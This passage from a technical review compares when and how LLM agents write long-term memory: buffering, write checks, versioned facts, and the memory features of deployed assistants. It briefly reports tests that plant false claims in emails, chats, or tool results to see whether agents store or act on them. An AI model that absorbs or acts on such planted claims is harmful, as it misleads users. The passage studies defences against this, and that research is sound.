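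The system finds topic boundaries without a language model. The writer also receives names and references from recent segments, so it can identify who "she" is even if the name came up before the boundary. *LycheeMemory V2* reports that the system used 86% fewer tokens than A-Mem to build its LoCoMo memories. It attributes the savings to batching and says topic boundaries keep related evidence together. LightMem's results are consistent with this, since a larger buffer mainly reduced the number of calls while topic boundaries improved accuracy.

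Dos Santos Filho found in *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) that a simple rule can sometimes do as well as an elaborate merge. The study examines the parts of Memory-TCG, a consolidation routine for histories that several agents share. The routine, inspired by a theory of sleep, samples stored records, looks for duplicates and contradictions, and proposes which records to keep visible. A person or program starts it with a command, and it uses no language model.

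In one test with 480 artificial facts and a 1,024-token output limit, the routine returned 44% of the decisions currently in force. Showing recent records returned 6%, and the output had room for at most 58%. But a one-line rule that kept the latest explicit decision on each subject, and didn't let a passing mention replace it, also returned 44%. This rule matched the full routine in all nine combinations of history length and output size. A rule that kept the latest record of any kind returned none of the current decisions, because later mentions had replaced them all.

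The full routine did find contradictions, which the simple rule doesn't look for. In the smallest history, it found all four and raised five false alarms. In the larger histories, its list of contradictions came last and didn't fit in the output. Reserving a fifth of a 4,096-token output for this list made room for all 40 contradictions in the 480-fact history, along with six false alarms, without losing any decisions.

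The artificial records are labelled by subject and by whether they are decisions. The simple rule would look worse in a real chat, where an agent would have to recognise for itself that "it'll be Porto" is a decision about the move. The study also didn't vary when the routine ran. But an agent could apply the same rule immediately after each remark or during a later merge, so the rule's benefit doesn't depend on a buffer.

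The table compares these designs with GAM and MemoryOS.

| System | What triggers a write | Amount written at once | Original words | Test related to timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | Topic boundary, checked when a session ends, the conversation pauses or the buffer fills up | About 8 utterances on LoCoMo | Archived and used in answers | Buffering removed; topics against sessions and fixed windows |
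| MemoryOS | Short-term buffer fills up | Depends on buffer size | Filed with summaries and a profile | Larger buffer |
| LightMem | Buffer of topics fills up | Up to 1,024 tokens in tests | Kept with the summaries after word removal | Buffer sizes from 0 to 1,024 tokens; before and after the idle-time update |
| LycheeMemory V2 | Change of subject or size limit | One topic segment | Kept and searchable | Batching and choice of boundary |
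| Memory-TCG | Command | Whole history | Kept in an event log | None |

### Why the results point different ways

GAM's F1 score fell by 7.4 points when Wu and colleagues removed its separate buffering stage, while MemoryOS's fell by 2.6 when Zhou and colleagues made its buffer larger. These results could both be right if a moderate amount of waiting is better than either extreme. LightMem's accuracy with GPT-4o-mini fell at the largest buffer sizes, which fits this idea, but its results don't show that a moderate buffer beats the smallest one.

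The designs also differ in whether the agent can read material that is still waiting to be consolidated. *RecMem* (2026) describes a system that leaves most dialogue unprocessed and calls a language model only when similar content comes up again. When a question arrives, the system searches the unprocessed dialogue along with the finished memories. *eMEM* (2026), a memory system for robots and other agents that act in physical space, by default moves observations out of its first buffer after five items or two seconds, and they are then searchable while they wait for consolidation. With either design, waiting should do much less harm to answers about recent events.

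The systems also differ in whether they keep the original words after a merge. GAM answers from archived utterances, whereas Mem0 answered from its entries in Cai and colleagues' test, so it could not recall a trip that those entries left out. This may be why GAM lost only 3.4 points when it wrote memories from whole sessions instead of topics, while Mem0 lost essential facts as its batches grew. eMEM keeps the original text for a set period, then deletes it and keeps only a short gist, so a mistake in the gist may become impossible to correct.

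A buffer that empties only when it is full can put unrelated subjects into one batch, and a larger buffer makes this more likely. GAM and LightMem avoid this by dividing the buffer into topics before writing, and LightMem lost accuracy without that step. Zhou and colleagues changed how long MemoryOS waited before writing but didn't test topic boundaries in the same system, so some of the harm they found may come from mixing subjects.

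The systems differ in whether they change old entries. Batching seemed to help in the puzzle experiments by reducing edits, but waiting can't help GAM this way because GAM never edits an old summary. LightMem's idle-time update usually lowered accuracy, which suggests that putting off edits doesn't make them safe.

A memory system must handle outdated facts, but it can do so without a buffer. Zep marks old relationships as invalid instead of deleting them. On LongMemEval questions about changed facts, Zhou and colleagues found that 44.4% of Zep's answers contained the exact reference answer, compared with 15.6% of Mem0's and 20.0% of the model's answers when it received the whole history.

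### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would use one memory system, one model and one set of conversations, and build several stores that differ only in when and how the agent writes. Five schedules would cover the main possibilities:

- after every exchange, with the ten previous messages as context
- at the end of each topic
- at random points, with pieces of the same lengths as the topics
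- at the end of each session
- at the end of each topic, but with each write held back for one more session

Researchers could make the random pieces by shuffling the order of the topic lengths. Comparing the second schedule with the last would isolate the effect of delay, because the model would write from the same pieces in both. AgingBench ran a similar test, delaying a summary by one session, and found no benefit, but its summary was repeatedly rewritten and cut to length.

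The researchers would build each store twice, once allowing the agent to edit old entries and once allowing it only to add and delete them, for a total of ten stores. They could then ask every question under four conditions, with the buffer searchable or hidden and the original dialogue searchable or hidden. They could use the same stores for all four conditions, as long as the agent's answers don't become part of the conversation.

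The conversations would need corrections within the same topic, later in the same session, and weeks afterwards. Some questions should come while the relevant remark is still in the buffer, and others long after the merge. The researchers would also check the stored entries against the conversation.

The test would have to be larger than most existing ones. If two versions of a system differ on 15% of questions, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.7 points with 500 independent questions and about 0.5 points with 5,000. A real difference of two points could therefore easily go unnoticed with 500 questions. LoCoMo's questions come from only ten conversations, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions would.

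If splitting a conversation at random worked as well as splitting it by topic, an agent could count turns instead of looking for topic boundaries. If waiting to store a finished topic made no difference, any benefit of a buffer would come from the size or content of the batches rather than the delay. If batching helped only agents that could edit stored memories, forbidding edits would be a simpler remedy.

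## Tests of other safeguards: checking writes, separating kinds of memory, and retiring old facts

Several research groups have built safeguards against false, misfiled and outdated memories, and these work with or without a buffer.

### Checking a fact before storing it

ConsistencyGate, the system that Zhang and Li built, asks a language model how strongly the source supports a candidate fact. The model answers with a number from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The gate asks K times and averages the scores:

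p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The agent stores the fact only if p is at least a threshold τ. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Suppose the user said they would probably move to Lisbon, but extraction produced "User has decided to move to Lisbon". If the five scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.58 and the agent discards the entry. "User will probably move to Lisbon" might average 0.98, so the agent would store it.

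Averaging smooths out random variation between answers, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. In a test on synthetic text, raising K from 1 to 10 increased the share of stored facts that were correct by at most 1.3 points.

For a more realistic test, Zhang and Li planted errors in real datasets. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 facts from the ten LoCoMo conversations, each paired with a version that has one wrong detail, such as "Caroline moved from Germany" instead of Sweden. MSC-Contam has 41 such pairs from Multi-Session Chat, a collection of conversations between people with assigned personas. The agent first processes the conversation, then receives both versions of each fact as chat messages. Without a gate, it stores every version, so half of what it stores from these messages is false. The table shows the results with the gate, using counts of facts inferred from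 the published rates.

| Backbone | False share, LoCoMo-Contam (%) | True facts rejected (of 50) | Errors stored (of 50) | False share, MSC-Contam (%) | True facts rejected (of 41) | Errors stored (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1 | 21 | 15 | 36.7 | 3 | 22 |
| Gemma4-31B | 18.9 | 20 | 7 | 26.9 | 3 | 14 |
| Llama4-Scout | 29.7 | 24 | 11 | 40.0 | 2 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0 | 16 | 8 | 32.1 | 3 | 18 |

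The gate lowered the share of false entries with every backbone model, while a filter that rejected facts at random barely changed it. But on LoCoMo-Contam, the gate also rejected between a third and a half of the true facts. Zhang and Li attribute this to facts that the speakers only implied or spread over many turns. For example, the gate gave a score of zero to the true statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the memory held this information inside a longer sentence about someone else. The gate rejected true facts even though the researchers had already put the correct version of every test fact into memory.

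Some of the stored errors are less serious than they look. In one case, the planted mistake was the date of a dance class, but the agent extracted only "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together", which leaves out the wrong date.

The gate could also block true corrections, and this problem could be worse in practice. In these two benchmarks, the gate compares each new message with existing memories. It rejects "I moved from Germany" because the stored country is Sweden, and it could reject "It'll be Porto" for the same reason if the stored city is Lisbon. The benchmarks contain no genuine changes of fact, so they can't show how many true corrections the gate would block.

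Real stores also contain fewer errors than these benchmarks. Suppose an agent extracts 500 facts, of which 100 are unsupported, roughly the rate Liu and Zhao found with DerivAudit. At Qwen's LoCoMo-Contam rates, the gate would remove 70 of the unsupported facts and 168 of the 400 supported ones, and about 11% of the remaining facts would be unsupported. At Llama-3.3-70B's rates, it would remove 84 unsupported facts and 128 supported ones, and under 6% of the remaining facts would be unsupported.

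This calculation probably overstates how well the gate works, because the planted errors contradict something in memory. Checkers accepted at least 59% of DerivAudit's unsupported entries, most of which contradicted nothing. On ordinary LoCoMo conversations with no planted errors, the gate changed F1 by between +0.4 and −3.7 points, so at best it barely improved answers there.

### Refusing and undoing writes

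A database transaction is a change that either completes or leaves the data as it was. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's memory. A model proposes a new value for a fact and quotes the passage it came from. A program then checks that the quotation occurs in the source and that every word of the new value appears in the quotation, in the same order. If the proposal passes, MemTxn adds a new version of the fact and marks it as active, without overwriting the old version. If the proposal fails, the memory doesn't change.

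Cui and colleagues tested this rule on 60 supported values and 179 altered ones, all based on 12 LongMemEval questions. They made the altered values by inserting a negation, reordering the words or substituting words that weren't in the source.

| Checker | Altered values accepted (of 179) | Supported values rejected (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of words in the quotation | 179 | 0 |
| At least 95% of words in the quotation | 64 | 0 |
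| Qwen as judge | 72 | 3 |
| Qwen combined with word matching | 49 | 3 |
| All words, in order | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen judge accepted 40% of the altered values, which is further evidence that language models let errors through when they check memory writes. The word-order rule's perfect score is less impressive, because the researchers created the errors by breaking exactly what the rule checks.

The rule doesn't detect missing words. If the user says "I will probably move to Lisbon", the value "move to Lisbon" passes even though it omits "probably". Likewise, "I am not moving to Lisbon" would support "moving to Lisbon". The rule also checks only the value, not what the value is about, so it could accept DerivAudit's entry about Tim's four months of violin even if the quotation were about the piano. It would also reject a correct paraphrase such as "relocate to Lisbon". The rule is fast and consistent,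 but the errors it catches are uncommon in the audits of single writes.

The other half of MemTxn undoes writes. Before each update, it saves a list of which version of every fact is active, and it restores the whole list if the update goes wrong. Cui and colleagues tested this by damaging databases built from 58 LongMemEval histories and ten LoCoMo conversations. In the hardest setting, where 16 of 64 active facts were affected, MemTxn restored the correct state in all 272 runs. For two of the four kinds of damage, undoing only the fact that the update was supposed to change failed in all 136 runs.

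This protects against a write that damages more than intended, such as the AgingBench update that deleted 86 notes at once. But something else has to detect the damage and start the recovery. If nobody notices a false entry for a month, restoring the list to its state before that entry would also undo every correct update made since.

### Separate stores for facts, events and rules

MemGuard stores different kinds of knowledge separately to keep them from mixing. A model breaks each conversation into small entries, labels each one as a stable fact, an event or a rule of behaviour, and then rereads the conversation for anything it missed. MemGuard compares a new entry only with the 20 most similar entries of the same kind before it adds the entry, updates an old one or skips it. An event such as "User had instant noodles on Tuesday" therefore can't overwrite a stable fact about the user's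 usual diet.

When a question arrives, a model weights each store by how useful it estimates the store will be, and MemGuard divides its search in proportion. If it has room for 20 entries and the weights are 0.6 for facts, 0.3 for events and 0.1 for rules, it retrieves 12 facts, 6 events and 2 rules. It then follows links between entries, which can lead from a friend's experience with ibuprofen to the warning about asthma. An entry's score shrinks by 15% for each link after the first.

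On HaluMem, MemGuard stored 90.5% of the reference facts and made 70.8% of the updates correctly, compared with 74.1% and 62.1% for MemOS, the best earlier system. Its stored entries were 89.5% accurate, about 28 points above the best competitor. But Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4.1-mini and judged it with GPT-4.1, whereas the earlier systems were run and judged with GPT-4o. When they reran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a fifth of the benchmark, its entries were 74.5% accurate, which cuts the lead to about 13 points. MemOS still answered more questions correctly, 67.2% against 59.5%.

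MemGuard's clearest advantage was in declining to answer LoCoMo's adversarial questions. It scored 89.5% on them with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 68.8% for A-Mem. With GPT-4.1-mini, MemGuard scored 75.1% and A-Mem scored 64.4%.

To find out which part helped, Ha and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested them on PerLTQA, a set of questions about personal histories.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
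|---|---|
| One shared store | 76.3 |
| Separate stores | 69.7 |
| Separate stores, with the search divided by kind | 74.2 |
| Separate stores, divided search and links | 79.4 |

Separation alone lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, probably because it scattered the evidence for a single answer across stores. The complete system gained only 3.1 points over the shared store in ordinary answers, so separating kinds of memory seems to help only if the agent can reconnect them. A-Mem, which doesn't separate its notes this way, scored 80.6% with the same models.

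A related approach keeps what the user said separate from what other people claimed. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) planted false claims in simulated emails and chats, then asked 14 questions three times each. The agent never asserted a planted claim as fact when it used a memory graph that recorded who made each claim, but it sometimes did with stores that kept claims as plain statements without their source. An agent given the full transcript, which also identifies the speaker, resisted the false claims too. Recording who made each claim addresses the loss of sources that Zhan and colleagues measured, although Spencer didn't adapt the planted claims to the system.

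### Marking old facts as out of date

None of these checks helps when a correctly stored fact later changes. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking such facts as invalid instead of overwriting them. Zep stores facts as links between people, places and things, and gives each link four dates. Two record when the fact began and stopped being true, and the other two record when the system stored and retired it.

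Suppose the user says on 1 March that they live in Lisbon, and on 10 June that they moved to Porto on 1 June. Zep gives the Porto fact a start date of 1 June. A language model compares it with related facts, finds that it contradicts the Lisbon fact, and sets the Lisbon fact's end date to 1 June. Zep also records that it retired the Lisbon fact on 10 June. The agent can then say where the user lives now, where they lived in April, and what its memory contained on 5 June.

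This keeps the history that an overwrite would destroy, but it works only if the agent uses the dates when it searches. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found that Graphiti, the software underneath Zep, marks old facts as invalid when it writes, but that its default search ignores the marks. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) makes the same criticism of Zep. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, however, Zep prints the dates beside each fact it retrieves, which leaves the model to work out which fact is current.

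StaleBench uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for, with 468 reserved for the final test. A plain embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5%, but the old version usually remained among the top five. Murshed then compared two memories that always returned the same first result and differed only in whether they also returned old versions. When the results carried no dates, answers were more accurate with the memory that left out old versions, by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 points for another.

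Dates may not solve this completely. When Spencer gave a model separate dated versions of each fact, it answered 72 of 81 questions correctly. It answered 79 correctly when each entry described the fact's history in a sentence, such as "moving to Porto, after first planning on Lisbon". Spencer attributes the difference to outdated versions appearing among the evidence.

MemTxn's tests give a more direct picture of Zep in 2026. They use FactConsolidation, a benchmark in which later statements replace earlier ones and the latest is always right. With Qwen3.5-35B, Zep gave an outdated value for 6.6% of applicable questions, compared with 40.1% for plain search. Its F1 was 32.0, compared with 26.6 for plain search and 48.0 for MemTxn, which shows the model only the latest version. With GPT-5.4, Zep scored a point below plain search. Zep evidently suppressed old values well but often failed to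 supply the new one. MemTxn has an advantage on this benchmark because its rule of using the latest version matches the benchmark's definition of a right answer. Even so, it scored only 14.7 with GPT-5.4 on questions that combine several facts.

It is probably safer to hide retired facts from ordinary searches but keep them for questions about the past. *TOKI* (2026) describes a system that does this by moving the rejected side of each contradiction to an audit record. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) tested a similar design that uses a simple rule and no language model. The rule retires an old fact when a new one has the same subject and relation but a different value. Over four sets of 20 to 30 software changes, such as a new version number, the system answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 43% for a plain search. Without the rule, its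 average fell from 99% to 33%, so the rule accounts for nearly all of the gain.

Yadav sells this system. The test sentences were templates in which only one value changed, and the program recognised about 97% of the replacements. On messier sentences it recognised only about 44%, and Yadav set that test aside as flawed. Similarity between sentences cannot replace such a rule. In Yadav's sample, contradictions were slightly more similar to the original sentence than restatements were, because changing "8000" to "8080" alters less of the text than rephrasing does.

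Murshed measured this difficulty by shortening full names after the first mention, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard". The table shows how often the current fact came first in the search results.

| How the system recognises an old version to overwrite | Full names (%) | Short names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similar embedding | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Similar spelling, using a list of full names | 96.8 | 71.4 |

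Applying the spelling match to the question instead raised the last figure to 83.1% but left the old versions in the store. Matching is harder still in conversations, because a remark like "It'll be Porto" names neither the user nor the move. TEPA's score fell considerably when the labels showing which records belonged together were corrupted.

### What an agent could check when it merges a buffer

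Most of these safeguards act when an agent writes to memory, so they could run when it merges a buffer. If the buffer contained the remarks about Lisbon, noodles and Porto, the agent would save a list of its active entries, then write new ones from the finished conversation. A checker would compare each new entry with the user's words. The agent would file the remark about noodles as an event, look for older entries about the move, and mark any that the Porto remark replaces as out of date.

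Delaying consolidation makes some of these safeguards easier to use. MemGuard takes 17.8 seconds to write ten entries and MemOS takes 0.2 seconds, but the difference matters less if nobody is waiting for a reply. A writer with the whole discussion can turn "It'll be Porto" into "User is moving to Porto", which is easier to match with an old entry. If the checker rejects an entry, the agent can rewrite it or store the original remark while it is still in the buffer, whereas ConsistencyGate discards any fact it rejects. Saving a list before each merge would also let the agent undo a bad merge immediately.

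Checking entries at the merge lets the checker see the finished topic, which should help with facts that several turns only imply. But Liu and Zhao found that some checkers accept more bad entries when they see more history, and reject good ones when they verify several statements at once. An agent that merges many entries should probably check them one at a time.

In addition to the merge, the agent must leave retired facts out of its searches and connect related entries of different kinds when it answers.

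None of the studies described so far tested these safeguards together with merging at topic boundaries. The closest test is in *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different system from MemTxn. The system serves groups of agents that share a memory and take actions such as issuing refunds. New records wait in a staging area, hidden from the other agents. When an agent commits them, a program checks the writer's confidence, the dates, conflicts with existing records and whether anything they depend on has since been withdrawn. If two equally trusted sources disagree, the program holds the new record for a person to review.

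MemTX also tracks which records came from which. If an agent withdraws a record, the system withdraws the beliefs based on it and sets aside the affected summaries for rewriting. This could interrupt the loop in which an error persists after it is deleted, but only where the agent recorded the connection.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 invented cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without. With Qwen3-8B, MemTX handled 95.6% correctly, compared with 82.2% for the best alternative. With GPT-5.5, MemTX scored 75.6% and the best alternative 77.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Removing any one of the conflict check, the withdrawal of dependent records, or the rule that keeps private information private lowered the score by about 11 points. Removing the rule that hides unfinished records had no measurable effect on these cases, but in a harder set of 56, it made every failure-prone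 case of one type fail. In a separate test, success fell to 68.9% when agents could read all records regardless of status.

Isolating writes mattered for MemTX in some situations, but the checks at commit time did more on the main test. That may not hold for a dialogue agent, which usually has one user and no other agents reading its unfinished notes. In a scripted run of the harder set, MemTX failed six cases, and in four of them a false tool result led to an irreversible action while the record was still in the staging area. A dialogue agent probably has the same weakness, because it also reads the current conversation and can act on a mistaken remark in its buffer before any merge-time check has run.

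## What can be observed in deployed assistants

Most of the systems described so far are research software, and their designers explain how the systems write memories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only outline how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this, in help pages and announcements. These outlines indicate roughly when each assistant writes to its memory, but not how accurately it does so.

### ChatGPT

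ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes tended to go stale, according to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which writes memories from past chats. A newer version became the basis of ChatGPT's memory in 2026.

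Dreaming also rewrites memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. Without this update, ChatGPT might recommend takeaways in Singapore to someone back in California. But if the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the new note is false. This would be modality drift, because the memory now records a plan as an event. OpenAI doesn't explain what evidence the system needs to make such a change.

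OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the system "continually" updates a summary but gives no interval. Because dreaming draws on many past conversations, it is a form of delayed consolidation. It may not involve write isolation, since some versions of ChatGPT can still save individual memories during a chat. OpenAI doesn't explain whether dreaming writes each new summary from the original chats or from the previous summary. The rewriting experiments suggest that the choice of source could matter more than the update schedule.

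Users can read ChatGPT's memory summary, correct it and delete items from it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT mention a subject less often but doesn't delete the source. The summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT remembers, and the list of sources under a reply can be incomplete. A user can find a false memory this way but can't be sure there are no others.

### Claude

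Claude's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, updates a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. This is delayed consolidation on a fixed schedule. Users can also ask Claude to change the summary during a chat, and the change applies to the next conversation, so write isolation is incomplete.

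Anthropic has since moved most users to a system that saves memories during the conversation. iClarified's *Anthropic Unifies Claude Memory Across Chat and Cowork* (2026) dates the change to late August. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. Claude now has the new date in the next conversation, whereas a daily summary could have been up to a day behind.

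Anthropic has therefore largely given up delayed consolidation in its consumer app. It hasn't published a comparison of the two systems' accuracy, so the change is evidence that delays are inconvenient, but not that they cause errors. The new system stores memories as short files on separate topics, which users can read, edit or delete individually. This may limit the damage from a bad write, as separate notes did in AgingBench. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude edits a line of a file or rewrites the whole file.

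Anthropic still offers background processing to developers. In a published recording about its Claude Managed Agents product, Anthropic (2026) describes a "dreaming" process that checks and adds to an agent's memory between sessions.

### Gemini

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says users can type facts into Gemini's settings or ask it to remember something during a chat, then view, edit or delete each saved item. Gemini can also consult past chats, but the page doesn't mention a background summary or how often Google might update one. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini uses write isolation or delayed consolidation.

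The page may also be out of date. According to the page, Gemini Live, the spoken version, cannot use saved information, but Android Authority reported in June 2026 that Live had begun to use memories of past chats. Grush (2026) adds in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* that an activity log has largely replaced Gemini's simple list of memories.

### Tools for developers, and a smaller app

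*Sleep-time agents* describes how Letta, a platform for building agents with memory, can use one agent to talk with the user and search old conversations while a second edits the memory in the background. By default, the second agent runs after every five steps. This provides write isolation and a short delay, but because the agent runs after a set number of steps, a batch can end in the middle of a topic. Letta recommends an interval of five or ten steps because more frequent runs cost more and bring diminishing returns.

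Newer versions isolate writes less strictly. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, the main agent also updates memory itself when it learns something lasting. Background runs can start after a set number of steps or when the agent condenses a full context window. Developers can have the agent review proposed changes before they take effect. Letta also records every change in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, so a developer could find exactly when a memory changed from "likely to move" to "lives in".

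Since April 2026, Mem0 has only added entries, whereas in the studies described earlier a model could also update or delete old ones. Mem0's *Add Memories* states that "nothing is overwritten". Mem0 processes each request in the background so the developer's program doesn't have to wait, but it doesn't hold dialogue back until a topic ends. This design prevents drift in existing entries without delaying consolidation, but outdated facts have to be handled during search.

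Mem0 reports that its LoCoMo score rose from 71.4 to 92.5 with the new method, and its LongMemEval score from 67.8 to 94.4. The change to add-only writing may have helped, but the new scores also come from searches that can return 200 memories. That is more than the older Mem0 stored in total for one LongMemEval history in Cai and colleagues' test, which was 162 entries.

A less widely used app comes closer to the proposed remedy. In *Reglos*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe their company's personal assistant, which holds new messages in a buffer until there are enough to be worth processing. A model then extracts facts and compares them with older ones in a single batch. The system never rewrites a fact's text. If the user changes their mind, it marks the old fact as no longer valid and adds the new one. Each night, it writes a user profile from the facts that are still valid,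 so mistakes in one profile shouldn't carry over to the next.

Reglos answered 84.0% of LongMemEval questions correctly with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 78.8% for a search of the raw conversations. Yang and colleagues didn't test how much of this gain came from the buffer, and they report no error rates from the app's users.

| Product | When it writes | Write isolation | Delayed consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
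| ChatGPT | In the background, and during chats in some versions | Unclear | Yes, at an unpublished interval |
| Claude, current | During chats | No | No |
| Claude, older Enterprise system | Every 24 hours, or when the user asks | Partial | Yes |
| Gemini | When the user asks; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Letta, sleep-time agents | Every five steps by default | Yes | Yes, after a short delay |
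| Letta, newer version | During work and in the background | Partial | Yes |
| Mem0, current | After each request | No | No |
| Reglos | When the buffer has enough messages, plus a nightly profile | Yes | Yes |

None of these companies describes waiting for a topic boundary.

### What users notice

Grush, a technology writer, found that assistants improve as they learn about a user and then slowly get worse. Grush asked an assistant to simulate stock-market investments, making clear that it was only for fun. Almost six months later, while Grush was planning real investments, the assistant brought up one of the fake stocks and reported how much its value had risen. On another occasion, Gemini brought a fictional country from an old writing project into an unrelated project.

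The fake stock looks like a case of contamination, because the assistant treated a game as fact. The fictional country may have been recorded correctly and retrieved at the wrong time. Both examples come from one person's recollection, without logs or the text of the stored memories, so they don't establish how common either problem is.

Deleting a conversation may not remove what the assistant learned from it. Rojas (2026) reported this about ChatGPT in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, an article for the news site GCN with a headline that a memory summary can survive for "30 more days". OpenAI's help page confirms that a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, but gives no 30-day limit for saved memories. The limit applies to logs that OpenAI may keep after a user deletes a saved memory, and to information from past chats after a user turns off the feature that uses it.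 A saved memory that nobody deletes could last much longer.

Deleting only the chat also harms accuracy, because it removes the user's original words and leaves the note. If the note turned "probably moving" into "moving", the evidence of the mistake is gone. Claude's current system also keeps a memory when the user deletes the chat it came from, whereas the older one removed deleted chats from its summary. Deleting only the memory can fail too, because ChatGPT may learn the same thing again from a remaining chat. OpenAI therefore advises users to delete both.

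### Studies of real stored memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about people. Eighty users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember or forget something.

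The abstract describes 84% of the memories as "directly grounded in user context", but 84% is the average share of an entry's words that appeared somewhere in the user's current conversation or earlier memories. Word overlap is a poor test of accuracy. If the user said "I am not moving to Lisbon", the entry "User is moving to Lisbon" could score 100%, since "user" and "is" probably appear elsewhere in the history. The average overlap was 47% when entries were compared only with the message that triggered them.

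A second test is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the same material.

| Judgement | Share of entries (%) |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77 |
| Logically inferred | 14 |
| Weakly supported | 5 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4 |

About 9% of the entries, or roughly 185, had weak support or none. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". Two of the researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

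The true rate could be higher or lower. Some entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see, so it may have marked accurate memories as unsupported. But earlier memories counted as evidence, so a false memory could seem well supported if it repeated an earlier one. Liu and Zhao found 17% to 21% of entries unsupported, but they used different systems and checked each part of an entry separately, so the two results don't show that ChatGPT is more accurate.

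Dash and colleagues also found that the psychological information ChatGPT stored about people was mostly lasting. About half the memory entries contained such information. Of these, 73% recorded a desire or preference and 14% recorded an emotion, so roughly 7% of all entries described feelings, some of which may have passed quickly. The researchers didn't test whether memories had become outdated.

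In a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) collected 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found a similar share of automatic memories, with 95% saved without a detected request. They argue that ChatGPT stores temporary symptoms as permanent traits. One example, which they altered to protect the user's identity, records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever.

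Such a note could mislead an assistant long after the user recovers. Zaman and Hoque measured privacy risks rather than accuracy, so their counts don't show how often this happens. Symptoms were the main subject of 16% of the conversations with health information but only 4% of the health-related memories, so ChatGPT may have left most symptoms out of its memories.

Both studies cover the older saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote during conversations. Neither tests the summaries that dreaming now produces.

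### What outside observers can't see

Even people who use an assistant every day may not notice that its memory is broken. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) gave nine colleagues a companion called Lita for about a month. Lita kept facts about each user, observations about their habits, and a story of how it had changed. It was supposed to strengthen an observation whenever it made a similar one. But the program compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. As a result, Lita never strengthened anything in its observations or its story, and it discarded 73.6% of its observations about users.

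Users rated Lita's recall of past conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at the midpoint. The recall rating was reasonable because the store of facts worked. Users could list what Lita currently remembered but not what it had discarded, and the researchers found the fault only by examining the code and the complete record of writes. The ratings came from nine colleagues who answered anonymously, so they are weak evidence about users in general, but the fault shows that a list of current memories can be too little to diagnose a memory problem.

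No company appears to have published the rate at which users' stored memories become wrong over time. The closest available data are OpenAI's tests of successive versions of ChatGPT. According to Windows Report, scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over time. The last test covers questions whose right answer changes over time, and the 2026 system still failed about a quarter of it. These scores compare different versions of ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the memories stored for one user become more or less accurate over a year.

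Users can't tell from their own experience whether an assistant seems worse because its memory has drifted, because its searches return too many similar entries, or because the company has changed the model. In AgingBench, replacing the model that wrote the memory could greatly increase or reduce the loss of facts. Users also can't isolate the effect of when memories are written, because they have no second copy of the assistant that received the same conversations but wrote its memories on a different schedule.

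When Anthropic moved Claude from daily summaries to live writing, it also replaced the summary with separate topic files and combined the memory of its chat and task-running products, so a change in accuracy could have several causes. A company could isolate the effect of delay by randomly assigning consenting users to immediate or delayed writing, with the same model and memory format. It could then check saved versions of their memories against the original chats.
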